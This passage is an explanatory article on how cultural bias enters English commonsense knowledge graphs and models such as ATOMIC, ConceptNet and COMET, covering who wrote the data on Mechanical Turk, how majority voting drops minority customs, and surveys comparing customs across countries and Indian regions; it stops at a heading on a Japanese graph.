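# Cultural bias in English commonsense models: how North American crowdworkers and web text produce it, and what errors result

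## What commonsense models are, and what counts as cultural bias in them

Commonsense models are computer systems that supply the everyday knowledge people leave unsaid when they talk and write. For example, a reader who learns that a neighbour called the police can infer that the neighbour had a phone and probably a reason to worry. One widely used source of this knowledge for programs is ATOMIC, a collection of statements about what normally comes before and after ordinary events. *ATOMIC* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2018) includes the example that before "PersonX calls the police", "PersonX needs to dial 911". That is true in the United States, but the police number is 999 in Botswana, 17 in Burkina Faso and 1548 in Algeria, and the entry has no label showing where it applies.

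Commonsense knowledge is knowledge that speakers assume others share and so rarely state. Some of it is universal, such as the fact that objects fall when people let go of them. Some of it varies by place, such as which side of the road to drive on and what colour a bride wears, but is still common sense to anyone who has lived in one place. Palta and Rudinger (2023), in *FORK*, a study of food customs in question-answering models, point out that describing knowledge as shared by "most people" doesn't specify who those people are. Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026), in *Common to Whom?*, use the term cultural commonsense for knowledge that is widely shared within a culture and differs between cultures. The 911 entry is cultural commonsense, although it looks exactly like an entry that is true everywhere.

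### Triples, and three systems that use them

A triple is a statement in three parts: a head phrase, a relation and a tail phrase. *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) gives the example (dog, HasA, tail), which stands for "a dog has a tail". A knowledge graph is a large collection of triples, which can be drawn with the phrases as points, or nodes, and the relations as labelled lines, or edges, between them. The police example becomes (PersonX calls the police, xNeed, dial 911), where xNeed marks something PersonX has to do beforehand. The format has no slot for the place or group in which the statement is true. A contributor could write the country into the head phrase, as in "PersonX calls the police in Botswana", but the format doesn't require it.

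ConceptNet is the oldest of the three systems. According to its own site, *An open, multilingual knowledge graph*, it began with Open Mind Common Sense, a project launched in 1999 at the MIT Media Lab to collect everyday facts from the public. Speer (2020), in *ConceptNet in Context*, describes the goal as teaching computers the basic things that people know, in ordinary language so that non-experts could contribute. The 2016 version combined those contributions with several dictionaries, a portion of Wikipedia's facts and answers from online games designed to collect common knowledge. The resulting graph has more than 21 million edges between more than 8 million nodes and is built around 36 core relations, such as UsedFor and PartOf. The online dictionary Wiktionary accounts for 18.1 million of the edges, but Speer and colleagues credit much of the graph's character to the public contributions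 and the games, which yield statements such as "a car is used for driving". Every term has a code for its language, and the code for English is the same for speakers in Lagos and Chicago.

ATOMIC covers everyday events. Sap and colleagues took about 24,000 common event phrases from stories, books and other text, replaced the people with PersonX and PersonY, and paid online workers to write what would usually come before, accompany and follow each event. The answers fall under nine relations. Six concern PersonX: why PersonX acts, what PersonX needs to do first, how the event affects PersonX, what PersonX feels and wants afterwards, and what sort of person PersonX seems to be. The other three cover how the event affects other people, what they feel and what they want next. For "PersonX makes PersonY's coffee", the published answers include "helpful" and "needs to put the coffee in the filter",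 the second of which wouldn't apply to someone who boils ground coffee in a pot. The graph holds 877,108 triples, and an enlarged version, ATOMIC-2020, followed.

A knowledge graph can return only the triples it contains, but COMET (Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) can write tails for events it has not seen. It is a language model further trained on triples from ATOMIC or ConceptNet, and it generates a tail phrase from a head phrase and a relation. For "take a nap" and the relation Causes, a suitable tail is "have energy"; for "PersonX goes to the mall" and the relation for intention, it is "to buy clothes". Human judges accepted up to 77.5% of COMET's first-choice outputs when it was trained on ATOMIC, and 91.7% when it was trained on ConceptNet. The judges of the ATOMIC outputs came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, as did ATOMIC's writers.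 Their ratings reflect what seemed plausible to people on that platform, so they could have accepted a tail that makes sense in one country without noticing that it is wrong in another.

### The tip in the restaurant script

This problem is older than neural networks trained on triples. In *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge*, Schank and Abelson (1975) proposed that a program could understand stories using scripts, which are stored accounts of familiar situations. Their standard example was a visit to a restaurant. In *Using Knowledge to Understand*, also from 1975, Schank wrote the restaurant script in four scenes. In the last, the customer asks for the check, tips the waitress, pays the cashier and leaves. Bower and colleagues (1979), studying scripts and memory, listed the tip among the restaurant's props, along with the tables and the menu.

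A system of the kind Schank describes uses the restaurant script to fill gaps in a story. If the story mentions only that John went into a restaurant and ordered a hamburger, the system adds that he sat down. It could also add that a diner in Tokyo left a tip, which is not the custom there. Schank did not regard the tip as essential. Only the eating and the payment define the script, so a customer may fetch the food in a cafeteria or pay the waitress directly. But the tip is still in the standard sequence, and the paper sketches no other restaurant script. Schank also remarked that people who do not know a situation cannot have a script for it, such as someone who has never been to a football game. That remark comes close to the cultural point, since people who have only eaten where nobody tips would have learned a different restaurant script.

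### Two tests for cultural bias

Palta and Rudinger turn such observations into a definition that experimenters can apply. They call a question-answering system culturally biased if it meets either of two conditions.

The first concerns a systematic preference for one culture's answers. It shows most clearly on underspecified questions, whose answers depend on a culture that the question doesn't name. For example, a model might face 100 choices between an American custom and a Chinese one, such as completing "The family sat down to breakfast and ate" with either cereal or rice porridge. If it picks the American custom 90 times, no single pick is an error, because plenty of families do eat cereal, but the picks together show a bias.

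The second condition applies when the question names a culture and so has a right answer. The system is biased if it is systematically more accurate for some cultures than for others. Suppose, in another invented example, that a model answers 100 questions about weddings in the United States and 100 about weddings in Indonesia, each with the country stated, and gets 92 of the first set right and 61 of the second. The model is biased under this definition if the two sets are about equally hard. That is difficult to ensure in practice, because whoever writes both sets may know one country better.

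The first test is hard to apply because the definition does not settle what an unbiased model should do with the breakfast question. The model might split its answers evenly, follow the number of people who eat each breakfast, or ask where the family lives. Palta and Rudinger mention requests for clarification as one possible remedy. If most of a model's users are American, assuming American customs arguably serves them well, but everyone else still gets the wrong answer and no warning of the assumption behind it.

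The definition was made for question answering, but it also fits COMET fairly well. The input "PersonX calls the police", with the relation xNeed, is an underspecified question, and "dial 911" would be one culture's answer to it. ATOMIC itself is not a model that can be tested, so the equivalent claim is that its stored tails reflect one culture's practices more than others'. Palta and Rudinger add two cautions that apply in all these cases. A test set can show that a system is biased but cannot prove that it is free of bias. Also, an answer labelled American may suit Canada just as well, so a preference for it does not show a bias towards the United States specifically.

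### Missing knowledge, wrong defaults and stereotypes

A bad answer about a culture can come from three different faults, which people often confuse. Emergency numbers illustrate the first two. If a model cannot give the police number for Botswana even when the question names the country, it lacks the knowledge. If it gives 999 when the question names Botswana, but 911 when a user in Gaborone doesn't name a country, it has the knowledge but the wrong cultural default. The cultural default is the culture whose practices a model assumes when nobody names one.

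Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, measured how much of the advantage of English-speaking countries comes from the default, the culture a model assumes when no country is named. They built 9,261 scenarios from profiles of social norms in 75 countries. In one, a guest hands the host a wrapped birthday present, and the model is asked what the host should do. According to the Indonesian profile, the host should put it aside to open later. Three open-weight models gave free-form advice, first with no country named and then with the country named. Without a country, the advice matched the documented norms of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States 22 to 26 percentage points more often than those of the other countries. With the country named, the gap fell to 7 to 9 points, so most of the Anglophone advantage in these models came from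 the default. The models' internal states support this interpretation, since they changed less when the United States was named than when any other country was.

Missing knowledge does not explain all the errors that remain after the country is named. In the same experiment, the models chose the documented behaviour from two options far more often than they produced it unprompted. Some of those choices may have been lucky guesses, but the difference suggests that the models sometimes recognise a norm and fail to use it. Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), in *TALES*, found a similar gap in stories about India. Their prompts stated where the main character came from, so the models did not have to assume a country. Annotators with experience of the places concerned still found misrepresentations in 88% of 540 stories. The team then turned the marked errors into knowledge questions, and the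 models answered 76.9% of these correctly in English, but only 59.8% in Indian languages. In one kind of error the team describes, a story presents khakhra, a ready-to-eat snack from Gujarat, as a freshly cooked breakfast. A model may make this error and still answer a direct question about khakhra correctly.

A stereotype is a generalisation about a particular group, and it need not be false. Bhagat and colleagues list clichés separately from cultural inaccuracies because a story can get every detail of a festival right and still treat the festival as all there is to being Indian. In *Culture is Not Trivia*, Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) argue that systems that search online discussion for statements of the form "in this group, this belief is widely accepted" can only learn stereotypes. In their example, some people in the American Midwest call fizzy drinks "pop", which is a habit. Many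 Americans know that Midwesterners say "pop", which is a belief about a group, and people who write about regional speech mainly express the belief. The claim is strong, because a writer may also report a habit from experience. But it does explain why adding a country's name, which corrects a wrong default, can also introduce a stereotype. The model then draws on whatever people usually write about that country.

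"Dial 911" assumes a North American setting, but it is not a stereotype because it mentions no group. A reader outside North America has to notice the assumption without help from the wording.

### Why countries stand in for cultures

To test a model for cultural bias, researchers have to decide whose culture an answer belongs to, and most use a label that is easy to obtain. Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) surveyed 90 papers in *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* and found none that explicitly defined culture. Most of the papers used region, language or both instead. A later survey, *CultureMINE* (2026), reports that 72.8% of its papers rely mainly on language and 22.2% on geography. Language is of little use as a label for English models, because English speakers in different places do different things. Country is the obvious alternative, since survey data are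 already sorted by country, people can easily state theirs, and comparing American with non-American answers is enough to detect a bias towards the United States. Adilazuarda and colleagues call the practice useful for that purpose but sociologically problematic.

*Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens* (2025) sets out the anthropological objection that states are political constructions whose borders do not enclose uniform ways of life. Palta and Rudinger ran into this problem when they checked their own questions with two people from each of three countries. The two Indians agreed on only 76% of the answers, and they differed over tipping, which varies across India. The Chinese annotators noted that some of the practices were not followed in their home regions but were followed elsewhere in China.

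Madhusudan and colleagues measured the variation inside India. They put 611 questions about everyday life to five people in each of five regions, and counted a region as having an answer when at least four of its five people agreed. All five regions had an answer to 132 questions, but they gave the same answer to only 52 of those (39.4%). The most common gift for new parents, for example, was bangles in the South and clothes in the East and West. The true level of agreement may be higher, because five people are a small sample for a region of India and the scoring was strict, with "silk" and "silk and cotton" counted as different answers. Even so, the differences between subjects are informative. Agreement was highest on traffic and transport, where rules tend to be national, and lowest on festivals and rituals. A country label therefore suits facts that a government sets for everyone, such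 as an emergency number, much better than it suits customs such as gifts for new parents.

Models can also default to some regions' answers within a single country. Madhusudan and colleagues tested eight language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 79 multiple-choice questions about India. The questions named no region, and the options were the differing answers of India's regions. All eight models picked the answers of Central and North India more often than chance, and those of the East and West less often. A test that compared India with the United States would have counted many of those answers as correct.

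## Who wrote ATOMIC, and how their answers were gathered

Mechanical Turk workers wrote the tails in ATOMIC, but researchers chose the events, worded the questions, set the pay and decided which workers to keep. Although none of them set out to describe a single country, most steps required someone to judge what was common, typical or valid. Those judgements favoured customs that appear often in English text and that most workers on the platform would recognise.

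### The list of events

Sap and colleagues started with 24,313 event phrases from a corpus of short stories, a collection of stories from blogs, Google's counts of phrases in English books, and the idioms in the English Wiktionary. They don't report how many came from each source. The best guide is a slightly earlier list of 24,716 events in *Event2Mind* (Rashkin, Sap and colleagues, 2018), compiled from the same sources with the same frequency thresholds. In that list, 13,627 events (55%) came from the short stories, 7,066 from the books, and about 2,000 each from the blogs and the idioms.

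The short stories come from ROCStories, a corpus that Mechanical Turk workers wrote too. Mostafazadeh, Chambers and colleagues (2016), in *A Corpus and Cloze Evaluation for Deeper Understanding of Commonsense Stories*, collected 49,255 five-sentence stories about everyday life from 932 workers, who could pick any subject they liked. The workers first saw examples of good and bad stories. In one, a family goes to its beach house every summer until a hurricane washes the house away. In another, a girl in middle school cheats on an exam and her parents ground her for a month. These examples suggest an American setting to somebody about to write a story, though such things happen in other countries as well.

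One worker wrote 3,057 of the stories in ROCStories, about 6% of the corpus. An event from ROCStories had to occur only five times to qualify for ATOMIC's list, and the published rule doesn't require five different writers, so one prolific contributor could have put an event on the list alone. For blogs the threshold was 100 occurrences, and from the book counts the researchers took the 10,000 most frequent events. A ceremony that few English-language authors write about was unlikely to qualify through any of these sources.

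The frequency rule also affected the details inside an event. The researchers replaced a verb's object with a blank unless the two occurred together often enough. Rashkin and colleagues give "PersonX eats pasta for dinner" as a phrase common enough to keep, and "PersonX eats ___ for dinner" as the form that rarer dinners take. A Nigerian dinner of eba and egusi soup would probably have become a blank. The workers would then have answered a question about an unspecified dinner, with no reason to mention washing their hands before eating eba with them. Only 22% of the events in *Event2Mind* contain a blank, so most of the list consists of fully worded events that were frequent in the English sources.

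### PersonX

Replacing names with PersonX and PersonY was meant to help a model learn about events in general, but it removed a hint about where the event takes place. It also removed age, rank and family relationship unless the rest of the phrase mentioned them. ATOMIC's tails for "PersonX pays PersonY a compliment" include that PersonY will smile and will compliment PersonX back. Whether that is a normal reply can depend on whether PersonY is a friend, an employer or a mother-in-law, and on how people show modesty where the event takes place. The worker had to imagine the two people, and most likely imagined people like those they knew.

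Place names stayed in the text of the events. Sap and colleagues suggested that future work might replace them too, as in "PersonX moves to CityX". This would make the events even more general and remove one of the few remaining clues to location.

For events with several people, three workers marked which mentions could refer to the same person, and ATOMIC kept a reading if at least two of them found it valid. Their judgments depended mostly on grammar and plausibility, such as whether PersonX breaks PersonX's own arm or PersonY's, but customs could occasionally matter. For example, a worker who has never seen somebody greet an elder by touching their feet might accept "PersonX touches PersonX's feet" as a stretching exercise but hesitate over "PersonX touches PersonY's feet".

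### The answers

The researchers divided the nine relations among four tasks: intentions and reactions, needs and wants, effects, and attributes. For each event and relation, up to three workers could each write up to four answers, for a maximum of twelve. The finished graph has about four (877,108 triples, divided by 24,313 events and nine relations). Some relations don't apply to every event, and workers who gave the same answer produced only one triple.

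In the published form, Sap and colleagues asked workers for what is usual, such as whether PersonX "typically" needs to do anything before the event and what PersonX "likely" wants to do next. Someone who knows two ways of celebrating a birthday would reasonably answer with the one that is typical where they live. Sap and colleagues did want variety, and they chose free text partly because a fixed list of answers would limit what people could express. Their example of variety is that PersonX may have needed to brew coffee or buy it before drinking it, but the same person in the same town can give both answers.

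Asking people directly also avoided reporting bias, a problem in knowledge extracted from text that arises because how often people write about things doesn't match how often they happen. Workers could state things that usually go unwritten because they are too obvious, though this was limited to what the workers themselves found obvious.

An answer could stay in ATOMIC even if only one worker gave it. Of the graph's 309,515 distinct phrases, only 47,356 appear more than once, so about 85% occur a single time. Many of these are unusual wordings of ordinary ideas, but if one worker described an uncommon custom, that would normally stay in the graph too. This makes the step more open to uncommon customs than any other in the procedure.

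For quality control, Sap and colleagues removed ATOMIC workers they considered unreliable, using manual and semi-automatic methods that they don't describe further. For *Event2Mind*, Rashkin and colleagues removed workers who often disagreed with the others. If Sap and colleagues used a similar measure, they could have mistaken a careful worker with different customs for a careless one. This would probably have affected few workers, because most questions about feelings and intentions have similar answers across cultures, but any such removals would have favored the majority's customs.

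### What the 86.2% measures

To check the answers, Sap and colleagues took 100 events from ATOMIC's test set and asked five Mechanical Turk workers per event to select all the answers they thought were valid. On average, the workers accepted 86.2% of the answers. The rate was 95.2% for how PersonX feels afterwards, 82.0% for what PersonX needs to do first (the relation that contains "dial 911" and the coffee filter), and lowest, at 78.4%, for what sort of person PersonX seems to be.

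The 100 events are about 0.4% of the list, and nobody checked the answers for the other events this way. In *(COMET-)ATOMIC 2020*, Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020) later described ATOMIC as "collected and validated completely through crowdsourcing", which a reader could take to mean that workers had approved every triple. The 2018 test is good evidence against carelessness and nonsense, but, like the ratings of COMET's outputs, it can't reveal an assumption that the raters share with the writers, who came from the same platform.

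### What ATOMIC-2020 added and what it left out

ATOMIC-2020 has 1.33 million triples and 23 relations. It includes the original ATOMIC and about 34,000 new social triples, which Hwang and colleagues collected in the same way. Most of the other new material also came from Mechanical Turk workers. They named objects that people need during an event and what the objects are for, gave reasons why somebody might fail to achieve a goal, filled in blanks, and wrote short sequences of events. The published examples seem to come from a particular kind of household. Bread is for making French toast, a popcorn bucket can serve as a hat at a costume party, and the obstacles to adopting a cat include an allergy, a lack of pet stores nearby and a landlord who doesn't allow pets. An allergy would be an obstacle anywhere, but a lack of pet stores is an obstacle only where people get their cats from shops.

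The remaining 172,000 triples came from ConceptNet, whose English portion then held 3.4 million. Hwang and colleagues discarded dictionary knowledge, unreliable entries and what they call deterministic information, which includes geographic facts like Shenzhen being in China. They preferred experience to facts, and general knowledge to highly specific knowledge such as personal names.

These choices suit the goal of teaching language models what they did not already express well, since a model can easily learn from text that Shenzhen is in China. But the preference for general knowledge makes statements that name a place less likely to be selected. A triple that links a custom to a place gives a model some idea of where the custom applies, while the same custom looks universal if the place is missing. It is unclear how many such triples the selection removed. The rule about geographic facts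 covers Shenzhen, but it may or may not cover a statement that kimonos are found in Japan.

People voted on only a small part of the finished graph, as the table sets out.

| Part of ATOMIC-2020 | Reported size | What workers checked |
|---|---|---|
| Triples from the original ATOMIC | 877,000 | Answers for 100 events, in the 2018 test |
| New social triples | 34,000 | No separate vote described |
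| New triples on object uses, obstacles, blanks and event sequences | About 310,000 | No separate vote described |
| Triples from ConceptNet | 172,000 | A random 10% of each selected relation; every triple for three relations |
| The finished graph | 1.33 million | 3,000 random triples, with three raters each |

Workers checked three ConceptNet relations item by item: HasProperty, CapableOf and MotivatedByGoal. The check was partly meant to remove prejudiced descriptions of people, so it was one place where the researchers looked directly for social bias. A triple describing some nationality as lazy would be a candidate for removal, but one based on an unstated assumption of American habits would not, because it describes no group.

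For the test of 3,000 triples, Hwang and colleagues recruited 173 Mechanical Turk workers through a qualification exercise. Candidates judged six triples that the researchers had picked from ATOMIC and ConceptNet. They passed if all six judgements were acceptable, or if five were and they gave a reasonable written defence of the sixth. The exercise selected people whose sense of what is ordinary matched the researchers', although it allowed one reasonably defended disagreement.

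Each rater then marked a triple as true always or often, true sometimes or likely, far-fetched or never true, or invalid. The first two counted as acceptance. Raters could also choose "No Judgment" if the concepts were too unfamiliar to assess fairly. The majority of the three raters decided each result. For ATOMIC-2020, 91.3% of the rated triples were accepted, 6.5% were rejected and 2.2% received no judgement. The test measured the graph's accuracy, and Hwang and colleagues do not describe deleting the triples that failed.

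The "No Judgment" option is a sensible safeguard, because a rater who has never heard of a dish doesn't have to call a statement about it false. Hwang and colleagues ran the same test on three other graphs, and most of the triples without a judgement came from TransOMCS, which a program had extracted from web text. Their examples, which they don't assign to particular graphs, include a type of bacteria, a drug combination, a statement about somebody called Singh and one placing the Falkland Islands in Argentina. They add that raters sometimes used the option to avoid rejecting a doubtful triple. In ATOMIC-2020, only 2.2% of the triples went without a judgement. A low rate is usually a good sign for a dataset, but here it also fits the suspicion that the writers and raters had much the same background, since the raters found very little in the graph unfamiliar.

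In the same test, raters accepted only 82.3% of the object-use triples in ATOMIC-2020, compared with 96.3% for the closest relation in ConceptNet. Hwang and colleagues had deliberately asked workers for atypical uses of objects, and they attributed the difference to raters finding such uses far-fetched. Raters judged whether a statement was true or likely, so they could reject a use that was merely possible, such as wearing a popcorn bucket as a hat. They can reject a custom from a distant country for the same reason, even if millions of people follow it.

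### Were the workers North American?

Bhatia and Shwartz (2023) state in *GD-COMET* that COMET learned from inferences "collected from North American crowdsource workers", citing Sap and colleagues' original ATOMIC paper. The claim is plausible, but Sap and colleagues don't make it. They name Mechanical Turk without giving the workers' countries or mentioning any limit on location. The published question form can't show whether there was a limit, because requesters on Mechanical Turk set location limits separately from the form.

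Such omissions are common. *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks* (2025) covers 29 papers whose datasets involved human annotators, and 17 of them reported no demographic information. The papers that did name a country or region named the United States, Canada or North America.

The ATOMIC paper's best clue to where its workers lived is a footnote on pay, in which Sap and colleagues compare their rate of more than $12 an hour with a US federal minimum wage that they put at $8. This is weak evidence, because researchers in Seattle might well use the American minimum as their standard wherever the workers lived. *Complex Reasoning over Logical Queries on Commonsense Knowledge Graphs* (2024), which extends ATOMIC-2020 with 1,300 new inferences, also compares its pay of $16 an hour with US minimum wages, but it states that no personal information was collected about the Mechanical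 Turk participants.

Related datasets offer better evidence. For *Social Bias Frames* (2019), Sap, Gabriel and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to explain what offensive posts imply, and accepted only workers in the United States and Canada. That project and ATOMIC share a first author, several other authors and a platform, and appeared about a year apart. Of the 137 workers on *Social Chemistry 101* (2020), a dataset of everyday social norms, 94% had spent at least ten years in the United States. *COBRA Frames* (2023), another dataset on offensive statements, also used only workers in the United States or Canada.

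This makes it likely that ATOMIC had a similar restriction, but doesn't prove it. Sap, Gabriel and colleagues had a reason to limit raters' location when they studied offensive language. They say they take an American view of bias and power, and a rater who doesn't know the history of an American slur can't explain it. ATOMIC's questions about things like making coffee don't obviously need the same limit.

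If anyone on Mechanical Turk could answer, the platform's demographics give a rough idea of who may have done so. *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers* (Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis, 2018) reports a survey of the platform from March 2015 to July 2017, not long before ATOMIC appeared. The researchers posted a short questionnaire every 15 minutes, paid five cents for each response, and let each worker respond once every 30 days. They received 84,511 responses from 39,461 people. Of the workers, 75% were in the United States, 16% in India, 1.1% in Canada, 0.7% in Britain and 0.35% in the Philippines.

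Surveys of this kind miss people who don't want to answer them. Difallah and colleagues could estimate the effect because they surveyed many of the same workers repeatedly, and they found that Indian workers were especially willing to take part. They put the true Indian share at 10% to 14%. The Pew Research Center cites similar figures for early 2016, with 80% of respondents in the United States, but these come from the same survey project and so aren't independent confirmation. Pew also notes that the site was available only in English.

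The workforce's mix of nationalities changed over time. *Who Are the Crowdworkers?*, an earlier study, describes a shift from a mostly American workforce towards an international one with many young, well-educated Indians. Difallah and colleagues later saw the American share drop sharply around May 2016 and then slowly recover. They attribute the drop to Amazon relaxing a 2012 restriction on new workers from abroad. The American share also varied within a day, from about 45% at 10:00 UTC to about 90% at midnight UTC. Tasks posted in the afternoon, Seattle time, would have reached a far more American group than tasks posted at two in the morning.

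If recruitment was limited to the United States and Canada, the survey shares imply that nearly 99% of the eligible workers were in the United States, so "American" would describe the workforce more accurately than "North American". Without that limit, Americans would still have been a large majority, but Indian workers might have written roughly 90,000 to 120,000 of the 877,000 triples if they contributed in proportion to their numbers. Nobody could identify those triples, because the graph doesn't record where a writer lived.

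The platform is documented, and it is safe to infer that most of the workers were American. It is a reasonable guess that all of them were North American, but later papers have repeated this as fact.

Location is also only a rough guide to customs, since somebody living in Chicago may have grown up in Lagos. The related datasets suggest that this kind of variety was limited, though. In *Social Bias Frames*, 82% of the workers were White and 4% each were Asian, Hispanic and Black. In *Social Chemistry 101*, 89% identified as white and 7% as Black. If ATOMIC's workers were similar, the graph leans towards the United States and, within it, towards white Americans.

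### How a minority custom drops out

A custom's chance of being recorded depends on whether one worker's answer is enough or a majority has to agree. If a share *p* of workers know the custom and three workers see the question, the chance that none of them knows it is (1 − *p*)³, and the chance that at least two know it is 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³.

If 5% of workers know the custom, the chance that none of the three does is 0.95³, or about 86%. The chance that two or three know it, and so form a majority, is about 0.7%. Other shares give the following results.

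| Share of workers who know the custom | At least one of three knows it | A majority of three would endorse it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.3% | 0.7% |
| 12% | 31.9% | 4.0% |
| 30% | 65.7% | 21.6% |
| 75% | 98.4% | 84.4% |

On a Mechanical Turk open to all countries, the 12% row roughly represents a custom that every Indian worker knows and nobody else does, and the 75% row roughly represents a custom that only Americans know. Majority voting enlarges the larger group's advantage, because Americans outnumber Indians by about six to one in this example, but an American custom is 21 times as likely to win the vote.

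The middle column corresponds to the way workers wrote ATOMIC's answers. It gives an upper limit, because a worker who knows a custom may still leave it out, particularly when the question asks what people typically do. The right-hand column corresponds to the test of ATOMIC-2020 and can be too low, because raters may accept an unfamiliar custom that sounds plausible. Most people would probably agree that a wedding guest might bring money in an envelope, even if they had never done it themselves.

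The formulas also assume that the three workers were drawn independently from the same pool. They were not, because workers who are online at the same hour tend to live in the same part of the world. Suppose that half the questions go out when 10% of the active workers know the custom, and half when nobody does. The average is still 5%, but the chance that a majority knows it doubles to 1.4%, and the chance that none of the three does rises slightly to 86.5%. This grouping makes a custom more common in a few parts of the graph and rarer elsewhere, without changing the general result. A person who answers thousands of questions can also fill part of the graph with one family's habits.

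Raters voted on so few of ATOMIC's triples that majority rule can't have removed many customs from it directly, but it does affect the accuracy score. If 30 of the 3,000 triples in the test described real customs that 5% of raters know, and the other raters rejected or skipped them, fewer than one of the 30 would be likely to pass. The graph's measured accuracy would then be about one percentage point lower than if those triples had described American customs. A team that worked to include more of the world's customs would therefore lower its measured accuracy.

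## What changes when people elsewhere answer the same questions

ATOMIC does not record where its writers lived, so nobody can sort its triples by country and compare them. A more direct test is to ask people in different places similar questions. A few researchers have done this, with small samples and mostly on subjects where they expected the answers to differ.

### Weddings and funerals in three countries

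Acharya, Talamadupula and Finlayson (2020), in *An Atlas of Cultural Commonsense for Machine Reasoning*, adapted ATOMIC's questions to ask about rituals. They chose events that occur nearly everywhere and have short, familiar names: birth, coming of age, weddings, funerals, new year and birthdays. Passover would have been unsuitable because most Hindus and Muslims have no Passover customs to report.

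The study has two versions. The pilot version covers coming of age, weddings and funerals in the United States, India and the Philippines. It had six participants from each country, which gives two responses per ritual in each country. The larger version leaves out the Philippines and covers all six rituals. It has 77 responses, 12 from a pilot and 65 from Mechanical Turk workers, or between six and seven per ritual in each country. The 12 are probably the American and Indian responses from the three-country version, so the two versions are not independent evidence.

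Respondents described a typical event "in your society". They answered seven questions that aren't in ATOMIC: where the event happens, when, how long it lasts, how many people take part, who the important people are, whether any of them is the focus, and if so which. For each important person, they answered 11 more questions about what happens before, during and after the event. Most of these follow ATOMIC, such as what the person typically needs to do beforehand, but respondents also said what the person uses during the event. The form replaced PersonX with the role the respondent had named, so the answers were about "the bride", for example, rather than an anonymous person.

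The answers in the three-country version compare as follows.

| | United States | India | Philippines |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long a wedding lasts | A few hours | Several days | A few hours |
| What the bride does beforehand | Plans the wedding, buys a dress | Gets to know the groom's family | Plans the wedding, buys a dress |
| How long a funeral lasts | A few hours | 13 days | 4 to 10 days |
| Where a funeral takes place | Often in a church | At home or at funeral grounds | At home or at a funeral home |
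| Coming of age | No ritual as such | No ritual as such | A small family celebration |
| How people feel after a funeral | Sad | Sad | Sad |

Most of the clear differences are in how long events last and where they happen, which ATOMIC's questions did not cover. Among the questions the survey shares with ATOMIC, answers differed most clearly on what someone needs to do before an event. For example, an American worker would be unlikely to write that a bride needs to get to know the groom's family, and possibly the groom, before her wedding. Answers about feelings and effects were much the same in all three countries.

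Acharya and colleagues compared the answers by reading them, and neither version of the study includes a test of statistical significance. If 30% of a country's people follow a custom, the chance that neither of two respondents does is 0.7², or 49%. This may be why no respondent mentioned the coming-of-age ceremonies that the researchers note are held in some communities, the *quinceañera* in the United States and the *upanayan* for boys and *ritusuddhi* for girls in India. The results for this ritual are also inconsistent, since a table in the paper lists the Indian ceremony as lasting a few hours, but according to the text the Indians described no such ceremony.

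Religion may explain some of the differences between countries. All six Indian participants grew up Hindu, and all six Filipino participants grew up Christian. A 13-day funeral is a Hindu custom, and a Muslim family in Kerala would answer differently. The researchers recruited participants through personal contacts, which probably made each group more uniform than its country.

The wording may have exaggerated the differences too. Asking people about weddings "in your society" gives them a reason to mention what is distinctive about those weddings, while ATOMIC asked its workers only what is typical. But because of the wording, every answer also comes with a label showing where it applies, which ATOMIC's triples lack.

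Two of the six Indians and four of the six Filipinos were living in the United States but still described themselves as Indian or Filipino and reported the customs of those countries. A filter that admitted only workers in the United States would have accepted these six workers.

### One questionnaire in five regions of India

The Indian survey by Madhusudan and colleagues allows a cleaner comparison in one respect, because every participant answered every question. The researchers took eight areas of everyday life, such as clothing and finance, from the *Outline of Cultural Materials*, a catalogue anthropologists use to classify customs. They wrote sample questions, had GPT-4 generate more, and edited the results by hand, removing questions that were ambiguous or about institutional facts such as government policy. The 25 participants, recruited through the website Prolific, had each spent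 most of their lives in the region they represented. Together they gave 15,275 answers.

People from the same region often gave different answers. For 96 of the 611 questions, no region had four out of five people in agreement, and the researchers dropped these. Of the 515 that remained, West India had an agreed answer to 354 and East India to only 276. A graph built from the answers of one or two people per region would therefore have recorded many personal habits as regional customs.

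When people in one place write a graph and people in another use it, only two places have to agree, so the 39.4% agreement among all five regions is too strict a test. Agreement between pairs of regions was higher, ranging from 60.1% for the South and East to 68.3% for the North and Central regions, counting only questions to which both had an agreed answer. An answer from one region would thus have failed to match another region's about a third of the time, though some of those mismatches are small because the scoring was strict.

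Deciding whether two answers describe the same custom is also hard. GPT-4o first compared the regions' answers, and the human reviewers overruled it in 28.9% of cases. Some differences are obvious. When asked about games at harvest festivals, people in the South named *jallikattu*, in which men try to hold on to a bull, while people in Central India named kite flying.

All five regions agreed on 22.6% of the questions about traffic and transport, 13.8% of those about education, 6.0% about food and 1.8% about festivals and rituals. These percentages are much lower than 39.4%, apparently because they count all the retained questions in each area, including those on which some region had no agreed answer. The ranking still helps in judging Acharya and colleagues' results, because they studied rituals, the area where India's regions agreed least.

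Madhusudan and colleagues then tested whether eight language models could give the regional answers. When a question named the region, 13.4% to 20.9% of answers were fully correct, depending on the model, and most of the rest were partly correct. These scores understate how often the models produced the right idea. In a sample of 100 partly correct answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 contained it but added too much. For instance, the agreed answer for West India was that people avoid black on auspicious holidays, and the models added remarks about mourning, the new moon and particular weekdays.

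When a question named no region, the models favored answers from Central and North India. A model with no preference would have picked each region's answer about 20% of the time, but the models picked Central India's 24.7% to 28.8% of the time and North India's 22.4% to 26.1%. Most of them picked West India's only 12.9% to 17.7% of the time. Better knowledge of Central and North India doesn't seem to explain the preference, because the models did about equally well on every region when the question named it, with differences of only 3 to 5 percentage points.

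Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that it comes from the large amount of Hindi text online and the reach of Hindi films, but they didn't test this. Another possibility is that the models favour whichever answer is most widespread, which would help regions that share many answers with others. That can't be the whole explanation, because the West shares answers with Central India nearly as often as the North does (65.0% against 68.3%), and the models still neglected it.

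Both this survey and Acharya and colleagues' were in English. People in different countries who answer online questionnaires in English are probably more alike than their neighbours are, so the surveys may understate how much customs vary. *BLEnD* (2024), a collection of questions about everyday life in many countries, avoided part of this problem with annotator guidelines written in each place's local language.

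### A graph written in Japanese

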